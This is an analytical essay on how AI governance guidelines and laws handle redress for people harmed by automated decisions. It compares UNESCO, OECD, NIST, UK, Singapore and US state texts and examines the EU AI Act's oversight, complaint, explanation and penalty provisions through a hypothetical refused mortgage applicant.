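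In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It asks that people be fully informed when an AI system makes or contributes to a decision, and that they have access to the reasons for any decision that affects their rights and freedoms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023 that transparency is often necessary for redress when an output is wrong or harmful.

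None of the seven texts specifies what the applicant must prove, even if she has access to the reasons for the decision. Nor does any of them require the bank to justify its decision if it withholds the information she needs.

### Who hears the complaint

UNESCO gives the most concrete answer. It says people should be able to make submissions to a designated staff member at the company or public body concerned, who can review and correct the decision. UNESCO does not require a different reviewer, so the employee who confirmed the applicant's refusal could also be the one to review it. Even if someone else did, the bank would still be reviewing its own decision.

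NIST also advises organisations to handle appeals themselves. Its framework says they should let users and "impacted communities" report problems and appeal a system's outcomes. The organisation should use what it learns to evaluate the system, and its monitoring plan should provide for appeal and override. An organisation that followed this advice could find, for instance, that most successful appeals came from self-employed applicants, and correct the scoring for all of them. But NIST wrote the framework to help organisations manage risk, so it lets them decide what a person who wins an appeal should receive.

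The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made "contestability and redress" one of five principles for existing regulators to apply. Under this principle, users and affected third parties should, where appropriate, be able to contest an AI decision that is harmful or creates a material risk of harm. The government expected regulators to make clear where people should take complaints, but said its approach would not create new rights or new routes to redress at that stage. In February 2024 it issued voluntary initial guidance to regulators, leaving each to decide how to apply the principles.

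The value of a principle that creates no new rights depends on which routes to redress already exist. A British mortgage applicant can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation and works to published time limits. Clear guidance on how to reach the ombudsman might help her more than another declaration that AI should be contestable. Similar guidance would help a rejected job candidate in Britain much less, because there is no equivalent ombudsman for job candidates.

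Under the OECD's accountability principle, everyone with an active part in building or running an AI system should be "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Their accountability depends on their roles. The principle does not specify whom these actors are accountable to, which Bovens calls the forum.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or making payments with little supervision, make it harder to say who may complain. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and to divide responsibility clearly among the companies and staff involved. It also recommends that a person approve sensitive steps, such as actions that are hard to reverse, and that organisations tell users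 what the agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

This advice is mainly about users, who are often not the people an agent harms. If a landlord uses an agent to screen tenants, the user who gets the contact details is the landlord, not a family the agent wrongly rejects. The requirement of human approval might protect the family beforehand, if the landlord counts a rejection as a sensitive step, but the framework gives the family no way to seek redress themselves afterwards.

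### What a complaint can obtain

The guidelines are vaguest about the remedy itself. In 2024 the OECD added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. "Repair" here refers to the system, so a bank could repair its scoring system and owe an applicant nothing under this provision.

UNESCO again goes further, calling on states to ensure that harms caused by AI systems are investigated and redressed through strong enforcement and remedial action, including remediation by companies. It also calls for an effective remedy against discrimination and biased algorithmic decisions. It says states should always be able to attribute legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, including in cases about remedy. A lawyer could draft a decent complaints law from these passages, but would still have to choose the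 compensation amounts, the deadlines and the court.

| Text | Who may claim? | Against whom? | Before which body? | On what proof? | By when? | For what remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2019) | People contesting a decision by a system or its operators | The identifiable accountable entity | Not named | Not stated, but the process must be explicable | Not stated | "Adequate" redress |
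| EU checklist (2020) | Individuals whom a system can adversely affect | By implication, the organisation using the checklist | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Correction of wrong decisions |
| OECD principles (2024) | People whom a system adversely affects | AI actors, according to their roles | Not named | Not stated, but organisations should supply information | Not stated | A challenge to the output |
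| UNESCO (2021) | People whose rights or freedoms a decision affects | The company or public body concerned | A designated member of its staff, plus state enforcement | Not stated, but people can obtain reasons | Not stated | Review, correction and redress of harm |
| NIST (2023) | Users and impacted communities | The organisation running the system | Its own appeal process | Not stated | Not stated | Appeal and override |
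| UK principle (2023) | Users, affected third parties and others involved with the system | Not specified | Existing regulators and complaint routes | A harmful decision or a material risk of harm | Not stated | Whatever existing routes offer |
| Singapore (2026) | Users of an agent | The organisation deploying it | A contact point | Not stated | Not stated | Not specified |

The "By when?" column is empty because none of the seven texts sets a deadline for a reply. This gap would trouble the applicant most, since a bank could follow all seven texts and still reply a year after the house was sold.

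Some of the gaps in AI guidelines on redress matter less than they seem to, because other documents already fill them. The OECD's 2018 general guidance on responsible business conduct ends by saying that a company that caused or contributed to a harm should help to put it right. Governments that follow the OECD's rules for multinational companies also run National Contact Points, which take complaints about companies and try to mediate but cannot order anyone to pay. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) has since applied due diligence to the adverse impacts of AI. Companies and the people they harm will miss the 2018 guidance and the National Contact Points if they read only the AI principles.

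### How far governments have acted

The wording of these documents cannot show whether governments have acted on them. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, looked for evidence of government action in 135 countries. A researcher for each country answered a questionnaire about government policies and actions between November 2023 and September 2025, and a separate team reviewed the answers. Together they assessed 376 government frameworks (laws, policies and strategies) and 828 government initiatives. "Access to Redress and Remedy" is one of the 17 policy topics in the index, which is partly modelled on UNESCO's Recommendation.

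Of the 135 governments, 128 showed some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was about 35 out of 100. In 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework on a topic, the researchers found evidence that the government had acted to implement it. The figure was 45% in the developing economies that the index groups as the Global South. These percentages combine all 17 topics, so they are not the implementation rate for redress.

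Training courses and workshops were the most common type of action, with evidence from 70 countries. Only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Training may make officials more careful, but a person with a grievance needs an institution that can receive it. People may not know that they have a grievance, because only 18% of countries had frameworks requiring governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems.

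For all 21 EU countries in the index, Adams and colleagues accepted the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) as binding frameworks on ten topics, including redress. They judged implementation separately for each country, but did not count how many people had obtained a correction or compensation. A high score therefore shows that rules exist and that the government has acted on them, but not that the rules work for claimants.

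Some of the clearest provisions come from countries rarely discussed in debates about AI guidelines. Under the Kyrgyz Republic's Digital Code of 2025, people can object to automated decision-making and appeal to a regulator or court. Neither the EU expert group's principles nor the OECD's name a body outside the organisation that made the decision. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law entitles people to request human intervention, give their views and contest a decision, but only if a machine made it alone. This right therefore has the weakness that Green identified in the word "solely".

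Such laws are exceptions in the Global South, where 78% of the framework cases in the index were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, warns that when governments can all point to a commitment, "recognition begins to stand in for remedy." Adams and colleagues call for redress to become central to responsible AI and for binding minimum rules on it.

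The index relies on public evidence, so it may miss a regulator that settles complaints privately. It also cannot show in detail what a claimant could do under a particular country's rules.

### A duty to notify that nobody can enforce

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examined that question in North Carolina. The researchers collected 49 documents on AI governance from 19 US states, published between 2020 and 2026. Of these, 31 came from North Carolina: 17 from the executive, ten from the legislature, two from the courts and two, used as background, from outside publishers. The researchers also interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. They used a language model to help code the documents by theme, but judged for themselves whether each provision was in force and what legal effect it had as of September 8, 2026.

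They proposed testing any rule on AI by asking who is affected, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct it. They applied these four questions to six of the North Carolina documents. They also separated duties on an agency from rights that a person can invoke. If an official neglects an agency duty, a manager can discipline the official, but the person harmed may have no way to enforce the duty.

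North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework, in effect since August 2025, says that a state agency "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted" by its use of AI. But it also says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state, so a benefits claimant who never receives a notice cannot rely on the framework to demand one.

Gaikwad and colleagues found no instrument in effect that gives people an AI-specific right to challenge or correct the state's own AI-enabled decisions. The state's advisory AI roadmap of July 2026 recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026. The mechanism would measure public sentiment and help improve the tools, so it may do little for an individual case. The roadmap also recommends that agencies disclose their use of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027 and appoint AI liaisons, to whom people could escalate concerns, by the end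 of 2027.

The roadmap promises that AI systems will not make final decisions about benefits. This provides human oversight by keeping a person responsible for each decision, but it gives claimants no new place to seek redress.

The finding concerns only North Carolina's own systems and the documents in the collection, and a claimant there has other rights. Anyone who applies for public assistance can appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, and finally a court, and can see the case file along the way. These rights address several of the six questions better than any AI guideline does, but they give the claimant no reason to raise AI's role if no one has mentioned it.

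North Carolina can write detailed remedies. Since 2024, people depicted in private sexual images, including realistic ones made with AI, have been able to sue for damages and obtain an order to destroy the images. Across the North Carolina documents, remedies were most specific when the wrongdoer was an individual and vaguest when it was a public agency. The council members the researchers interviewed pointed to limited legal authority and staff.

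US federal policy has left a similar gap. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people about the use of AI, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept human oversight and appeal but dropped notice and the opt-out. Someone can therefore have the right to appeal a federal agency's decision but never learn that an AI system contributed to it.

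## Why drafters leave redress out

All seven guidelines mention some way to object or report a problem, but none specifies when the mortgage applicant can expect an answer. Governments also write about redress less often than about oversight, which is meant to lead to it. Of the 135 countries that Adams and colleagues assessed, 72 have a law, policy or strategy that covers human oversight of AI, and 58 have one that covers redress. Outside Europe, 44% of the assessed countries cover oversight and 32% cover redress. Some other topics are covered even less often.

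At least seven reasons could explain why drafters leave redress out. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. For instance, if redress is missing because guidelines are voluntary, we would expect binding laws to include it.

### Guidelines cannot create courts

A voluntary guideline cannot give anyone a legal right to compensation or set up a tribunal to award it, and Adams and colleagues found that 164 of 215 recent AI frameworks were non-binding. The law was also outside the EU expert group's remit. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021) points out that the group dealt with "ethical" and "robust" AI and left "lawful" AI to others.

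A voluntary document can still describe a good complaints process. The United Nations Guiding Principles bind no company, but they set eight criteria for such a process, which Chatham House lists. For example, the process should be predictable and accessible, and the company should learn from the complaints. The people who drafted the AI guidelines could have copied these criteria, or suggested that a bank reply to complaints within 30 days, without any power to legislate. Some binding laws also leave redress out.

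### The product safety model

The EU AI Act is binding, but it gives the applicant no right to compensation. According to *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act's core structure comes from Europe's product safety regime. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the Act's rules against discrimination, notes that the same regime covers medical devices and children's toys. The manufacturer checks the product against set requirements before selling it, and public authorities can later order a defective product off the market. A child injured by a faulty toy has to seek compensation under separate product liability law.

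This division of labour works better for toys than for credit scoring. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes EU product liability law as covering only material harms, such as death and the destruction of property, and a wrongly refused mortgage is not that kind of harm. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) reports broad concern that the Act cannot protect human rights effectively because its enforceable articles centre on product standards. *The European Union's AI Act*, a book chapter on the final law, similarly criticises the Act for delegating critical tasks to providers without effective mechanisms for redress.

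The drafters could still have included redress under this model, though. The European Commission's original drafts contained no explicit individual rights, but legislators added a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation to the final Act. They could also have added a right to compensation. Smuha and colleagues point to a precedent in the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police forces handle personal data. It requires an assessment of risks beforehand, and it also lets people complain to a supervisory authority, challenge that authority's decision in court, and sue the organisation that broke the rules.

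### Trust in existing law

The drafters gave a reason for not going further on redress in a recital, one of the numbered explanations before the binding articles of an EU law. *Recital 170*, as published by the European Commission, states that "Union and national law already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights an AI system adversely affects. Recital 9, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, leaves all existing remedies in place, including compensation for defective products.

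Recital 170 then introduces the right to complain, which Article 85 creates. Under that article, the market surveillance authority takes complaints into account when it monitors the market (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). The article does not mention compensation. A complaint from the mortgage applicant might therefore help to correct the scoring system while she sought compensation elsewhere.

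Smuha and colleagues had criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for the same assumption, that people could find remedies by other means. They wrote that the drafters should at least have spelled out those means. The final recital does not name any either.

It is hard to tell how firmly the drafters believed what they wrote. The Commission later proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which would have been unnecessary if existing remedies were plainly effective. The UK government also seems to have been unsure. Its 2023 white paper relied on existing routes to redress but asked the public whether they were adequate.

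### Accountability read as audit

In the 2023 Chatham House paper, Kate Jones pointed out that people tend to read "accountability" as audit or oversight. A drafter who understands the word this way can finish the passage on accountability without thinking about remedies.

The UK white paper fits this description. It defined accountability as the expectation that organisations take appropriate measures to make their AI systems function properly, and gave documentation, impact assessments and audits as examples. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, took a similar view when it commented on the expert group's draft. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* defined accountability as controls that let an operator verify that a system works as the operator intends, and identify and rectify harmful outcomes. The applicant might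 get a harmful outcome rectified under this definition, but the bank would decide what needed rectifying.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists redress separately from audits and documentation because "accountability without a remedy is description."

Confusion about the word cannot fully explain why drafters leave redress out. The EU expert group placed redress under accountability, and the UK government made it a separate principle. Both recognised that redress is more than an audit, but they still left out the details.

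### Choosing who pays

A compensation rule for the mortgage case would have to make the bank, the software company, or both pay. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, finds that redress depends on whether the necessary parties accept a remedy or can be compelled to, and on whether the remedy is possible in practice. Drafters who want every party's support have a reason to leave open whether any of them can be made to accept a remedy.

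Some legislators have been willing to decide who pays for an AI's mistakes. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a North Carolina bill about professionals who rely on AI in their work. If the software made a mistake, its developer would not be liable, and only the professional would have to answer to the client. This would put the whole burden on the person nearest the decision, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

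Colorado's 2024 AI law gave people rights to correction and appeal but no right to sue under the law itself, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes. Soon after signing it, Governor Jared Polis joined its main sponsor and the attorney general in promising to revise it. KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that they cited concerns from the technology industry. The legislature tried and failed to amend the law in 2025, then replaced it in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new version takes effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

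The replacement also creates no right to sue. But the law firm Alston & Bird says people may still bring claims under existing consumer and anti-discrimination law, with fault divided according to each company's relative responsibility. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract.

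So legislators do not need to decide in advance which company will pay. English law offers another way to avoid that decision. In an example from A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a hospital trust might have to compensate a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool and then recover a share from the tool's developer. The patient has only one defendant, and the two organisations settle their shares afterwards. Since workable formulas exist, the obstacle is probably political. The Colorado dispute is only indirect evidence of this, because the industry's concerns went well beyond who should compensate whom.

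### Industry influence

Companies that might have to pay have an interest in vague rules, and some members of the EU expert group believed that industry had weakened the 2019 guidelines. In *No red lines*, published in English by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, or 26 including lobby associations. They also counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

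Thomas Metzinger, one of the ethicists, said that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included the scoring of citizens and research on autonomous weapons. Industry members then pressed to remove the term, and it does not appear in the final text. Ursula Pachl, who sat in the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, attributed its removal to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

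Other members criticised the process but were kinder about the result. Fanny Hidvegi, another member, co-wrote *Laying down the law on AI* for the digital rights organisation Access Now. The paper complained that the group's composition gave industry outsized influence, but praised the guidelines for building on human rights. In BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), three civil society members supported the guidelines and asked the Commission to review how consumers enforce their rights, including redress. Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best text on the subject anywhere.

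None of this shows that industry removed redress. The deletions that Klöver and Fanta describe were of the red lines and a section on long-term risks. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw unless the long-term risks section was removed. The Center for Data Innovation did object to the draft's "right to a human-centric appeal", which it found too vague for most businesses to commit to, but the final guidelines still call for people to be able to contest decisions and seek effective redress.

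If lobbying affected redress, it more likely did so by helping to keep the rules voluntary. Metzinger accuses companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging a debate about ethics to postpone or prevent legislation. The group did interrupt its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. But any delay was limited, because the Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021.

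### Harms too small for a claim

Suppose the bank's system overcharges 50,000 customers £40 each in interest every year. The bank collects an extra £2 million a year, but hardly anyone would go to court over £40. For harms like this, Chatham House recommends letting groups and their representatives complain about a whole system as well as a single decision.

This explains why individual claims would work badly, but not why drafters left them out. Drafters also had models for collective claims, such as the representative suit in India's Code of Civil Procedure, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points to as a route for harms that are "individually small and collectively large".

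Many automated decisions harm a single person enough to be worth contesting. A Houston school district used a private company's algorithm to identify teachers for dismissal. Teachers sued, and in May 2017 a federal court let their claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and abandoned the system.

### Which explanations fit guidelines and which fit laws

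The most convincing explanation for why guidelines leave out redress is that they are voluntary and their drafters read accountability narrowly. Guidelines have no legal force, which is why they offer no courts or damages. They also leave out deadlines and independent reviewers, which any guideline could recommend but which drafters are likely to overlook if they think of accountability as something an organisation does internally. There is little evidence that industry weakened the passages on redress, although industry pressure may have helped to keep the rules voluntary.

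Legislators leave redress out of binding law mainly because they follow the product safety model and trust existing remedies. These reasons are linked, since legislators can comfortably leave compensation out of a safety law only if they believe that another law provides it. The evidence for these reasons is also better, because the drafters of the AI Act stated that belief in the recitals. Disagreement over who pays and pressure from industry seem to matter more when legislators return to fill the gap, as they did in Colorado. The fact that many harms are small and scattered explains little about the drafters' motives in either case.

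### The case for leaving redress out

The drafters may have been right to leave redress out. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, gave the fullest defence of existing law in July 2026. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how English law would treat harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce concluded that the law can largely cope without a special liability regime for AI, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports.

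One argument for leaving redress out is that judges have fitted old rules to new technologies many times before. On this view, contracts will settle many disputes, and negligence law can deal with most of the rest. A radiologist, for example, owes a patient a duty of care with or without AI. A judge may also draw inferences in the claimant's favour if a company failed to keep records of how its system reached a decision.

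Special rules for AI could also make matters worse. Connected by Data's *Ada Lovelace Institute roundtable on the AI White Paper* (2023) records a warning that a separate regime might unhelpfully split AI harms from established forms of accountability and redress. For example, a bank might refuse two mortgage applicants for the same bad reason, one through software and the other through a clerk. Under a special regime, only the first would have the new rights, and she might spend the first year of her case proving that the software counted as AI.

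Redress rules also risk deterring useful systems. The Center for Data Innovation argues that AI is often less biased than the human processes it replaces, so rules that slow its adoption can leave people with worse decisions. Critics of Colorado's 2024 AI law said it would stifle innovation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the legislature responded by dropping the general duty of care and annual impact assessments.

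### Replies to that case

The taskforce answered a narrower question than the one the applicant faces. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* describes the taskforce's role as explaining how the common law is likely to deal with new problems. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) adds that its task is to promote the use of English law. The taskforce's analysis may well be correct, but a court's ability to find a remedy does little for someone who cannot afford to go to court.

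The taskforce also acknowledged, according to A&O Shearman's summary, that it can be hard to prove why an opaque system produced a particular decision. Liability without fault generally applies only if the AI is part of a physical product, so it does not cover the bank's scoring software. Courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless the law develops further.

Others doubt that existing law works well in practice. The data rights agency AWO examined British law for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Computer Weekly's *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports AWO's finding that, in areas where no specialist regulator has clear overall responsibility, data protection and equality law often failed to give people an effective route to redress. That frequently left them dependent on slow and expensive court action.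 The institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) concludes that redress can be unrealistic for many people even when they have legal protection.

Redress in the EU is not obviously better, despite the assurance in Recital 170. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* notes that the GDPR provides compensation only for harm that arises from processing personal data. Demková and De Gregorio, in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, find that the EU's regulatory approach has made remedies more fragmented and uncertain, even as it has created new ones.

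*What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, records 53 cases in which AI companies paid compensation, so people can get money without a complete set of AI-specific rules. But penalties mostly depended on existing law and an institution with the authority to enforce it.

The worry about duplication is easier to answer, because improving redress does not require a separate regime. In its *AI white paper consultation response* (2023), the legal charity Public Law Project called existing safeguards crucial but fragmented, and wanted the government to strengthen and clarify them first.

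The claim that Colorado's 2024 law would stifle innovation was never tested, because the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. Goodwin suggests that the new law's liability provisions may lead companies to adopt the governance measures that the legislature no longer requires. Silence on liability has a drawback too. When the taskforce opened its consultation, it said that the lack of AI-specific rules left people unsure whether they had a claim and against whom, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026).

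Existing law gives drafters a much stronger reason to leave out new rights to sue than to leave out practical details. A guideline could advise the bank to tell the applicant that software had scored her, tell her when it will reply and direct her to the ombudsman. None of this would create a new liability or conflict with an existing one.

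## What follows when the EU AI Act's oversight duty is broken

The EU AI Act turns some of this practical advice into law. From December 2027, its rules for high-risk systems will require the bank to tell the mortgage applicant that it uses an AI system to assess her, choose overseers with the authority to disagree with that system, and write down how it handles complaints. Suppose the bank is in an EU country and refuses her in 2028, using a scoring system that the software company first put on sale that spring. The employee who confirms the refusal has 60 files to review that day and no authority to reject a score.

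### What the software company has to build

Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, alongside hiring and decisions about public benefits. The oversight duty in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 27, 2026, concerns the design of such systems, so it falls on the provider. The software company can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the bank to put in place, or do both. Either way, the system must enable the bank's overseers to:

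- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

The company only has to do this "as appropriate and proportionate", so it could argue about how much explanation a loan officer needs to interpret a score. It has probably complied if it supplies an override button and an honest manual, even if nobody at the bank ever uses the button. The requirement on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because an overseer can know the risk and still follow the system, as participants did in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues.

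Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, than about lending, where one overseer is enough. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

### What the bank has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The employee could not reject a score, so the bank has plainly broken this rule.

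The lack of time is harder to classify. Sixty files in an eight-hour day leaves eight minutes for each, and Article 26 sets no minimum. Time arguably counts as support, but the article also leaves the bank free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, and the bank could argue that this covers workload. If the employee had been free to reject scores but too busy to read the files, the applicant's case would be much weaker.

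Deployers generally have to monitor how a high-risk system performs, but a bank meets this duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The bank must still follow the AI Act's own rules on choosing overseers.

The bank must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, which closes the gap in the OECD principles for people who never interact with the AI. It must also keep the system's logs with the records that financial law requires. The general minimum for keeping logs is six months, so an employer may have lawfully deleted them by the time a rejected job candidate asks about them seven months later.

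If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal could qualify. Article 26 does not require the bank to report the incident to the person it refused.

### Oversight and complaints in the impact assessment

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. This includes the mortgage lender, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* confirms it by naming banks and insurers. The duty does not apply to an ordinary private employer that uses AI to sort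 job candidates, but Article 26 still requires that employer to provide competent overseers.

The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and what harm it could do to them. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

Article 27 sets no standard for those arrangements and requires no deadline, independent reviewer or remedy, so a bank that wrote "customers may email our complaints team" might have done enough. The bank sends the results to the authority but has no duty under Article 27 to show them to applicants. The document could still become useful evidence. If the bank wrote that every overseer may reject a score, the authority can compare that statement with what the employee was allowed to do.

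The July 2026 amendments let the bank complete part of the assessment by cross-referencing the impact assessment it already makes under data protection law. This saves work, but the data protection assessment may contain little about overseers' workload or authority.

### What the authority can order

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act, and these can demand documents and carry out inspections. For AI that banks use in lending, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Under Article 79, if the authority finds that a system that may endanger people's rights breaks the rules, it must require the company responsible to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within 15 working days at most (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

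In the mortgage case, the authority could order the bank to let its employees reject scores. If the software had no override function, the order would go to the software company. These measures deal with the system and how people use it, but Article 79 contains no express power to make the bank reopen a past application or pay anyone.

The authority does not have to show that the applicant's rating was wrong, because putting a powerless employee in charge of oversight is a breach in itself. This makes the rule easier to enforce. But if a competent employee with plenty of time and full authority had reviewed the same rating and made an honest mistake, the applicant would still have lost the house, and nobody would have broken Article 26.

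Other public bodies can use the authority's findings. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, a body that enforces equality law can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation that the Act requires companies to keep. Where necessary, the authority must obtain it from the provider or the bank. An equality body investigating the bank could therefore see records that the applicant has no right to see under the Act.

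### The fine and where it goes

Member States write the detailed rules on penalties, within limits set by Article 99. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online legal reference, lists the ceilings:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including Article 26 | €15 million or 3% |
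| Misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure is the limit for large companies. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for giving the employee no authority. Small and medium-sized companies are subject to the lower figure, and the 2026 amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. If the software company is a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the amendments cut its maximum fine for a design that prevents oversight from €15 million to €3 million.

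Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of certain listed duties, but the list does not include Article 27, which requires an impact assessment, or Article 86, the right to an explanation. Member States must provide penalties for every breach of the Act, so the penalty for a bank that skips the assessment or refuses to explain a decision depends on its country's rules. Each country also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, which matters to people whose benefits a public agency has wrongly stopped.

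When an authority sets a fine, it considers how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered and anything the company did to mitigate that harm (Article 99(7), reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). A bank that expects a large fine therefore has a reason to find the people it wrongly refused, offer them new decisions and compensate them before the authority sets the fine.

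This is the closest the Act's penalty rules come to redress, and it depends entirely on the bank. Mitigation is one of ten factors, and the Act does not specify how much it should reduce a fine. The applicant cannot demand an offer or challenge one that is too low. A bank might get some credit even if it compensated only the customers who had gone to the newspapers.

The Act gives people harmed by a breach no share of the fine. When the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, fines a company, the money goes into the EU budget. Article 99 lets each country decide where the money from its own fines goes.

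### Asking the bank for an explanation

The applicant has two rights of her own under the Act. One, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, lets her obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

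The word "solely" does not appear, so an employee's confirmation of the refusal does not by itself exempt the bank. But a recital describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so the bank might claim that the employee's own judgement was the main basis. Because the employee had eight minutes and no power to disagree, that claim might draw scrutiny from an authority investigating the bank's oversight.

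An explanation could show the applicant what to dispute, such as a rating lowered by somebody else's old debt. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the bank's reply and does not require the bank to correct the rating or reconsider the loan.

The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a similar right in data protection law may take its place. For this reason, and because it covers only high-risk systems, Article 86 may have limited practical effect, according to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values. In the mortgage case, the right's main advantage is that it applies even if the machine did not make the decision alone.

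### Complaining to the authority

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the affected person, so a consumer group or the employee could complain about the bank.

The authority's duties to a complainant are much more modest. It must take the complaint into account and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not oblige the authority to investigate the applicant's case, reply by a certain date or give reasons if it does nothing. An authority may still choose to do all of this, and national law may require it to.

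*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, places a firmer duty on the AI Office when a national authority asks it to act against a company. The AI Office must state within four months whether it will use its powers, and give its reasons if it will not. Companies under investigation can see the AI Office's preliminary findings and its file, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine. The person who complained has none of these guarantees.

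The applicant can therefore receive an explanation from the bank and an acknowledgement from the authority, while the bank pays a fine and improves its procedures. The AI Act gives her no way to claim the loan, a corrected rating, compensation or an apology. She has to seek those under other laws, which Article 85 leaves intact.

### How the two rights entered the Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained neither right. Smuha and colleagues criticised this omission the same year and cited EU police data law as a better model.

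The two institutions that had to agree on the Act then took different positions. The Council, which represents national governments, settled its version on December 6, 2022, and the European Parliament's version followed on June 14, 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council's version let anyone complain to a market surveillance authority but left the authority to handle complaints under its own procedures. Parliament's version was closer to what Smuha and colleagues wanted. It would have required the authority to inform complainants of the progress and outcome of their complaints, and would have let people go to court if the authority failed to deal with them. It also added a right to an explanation.

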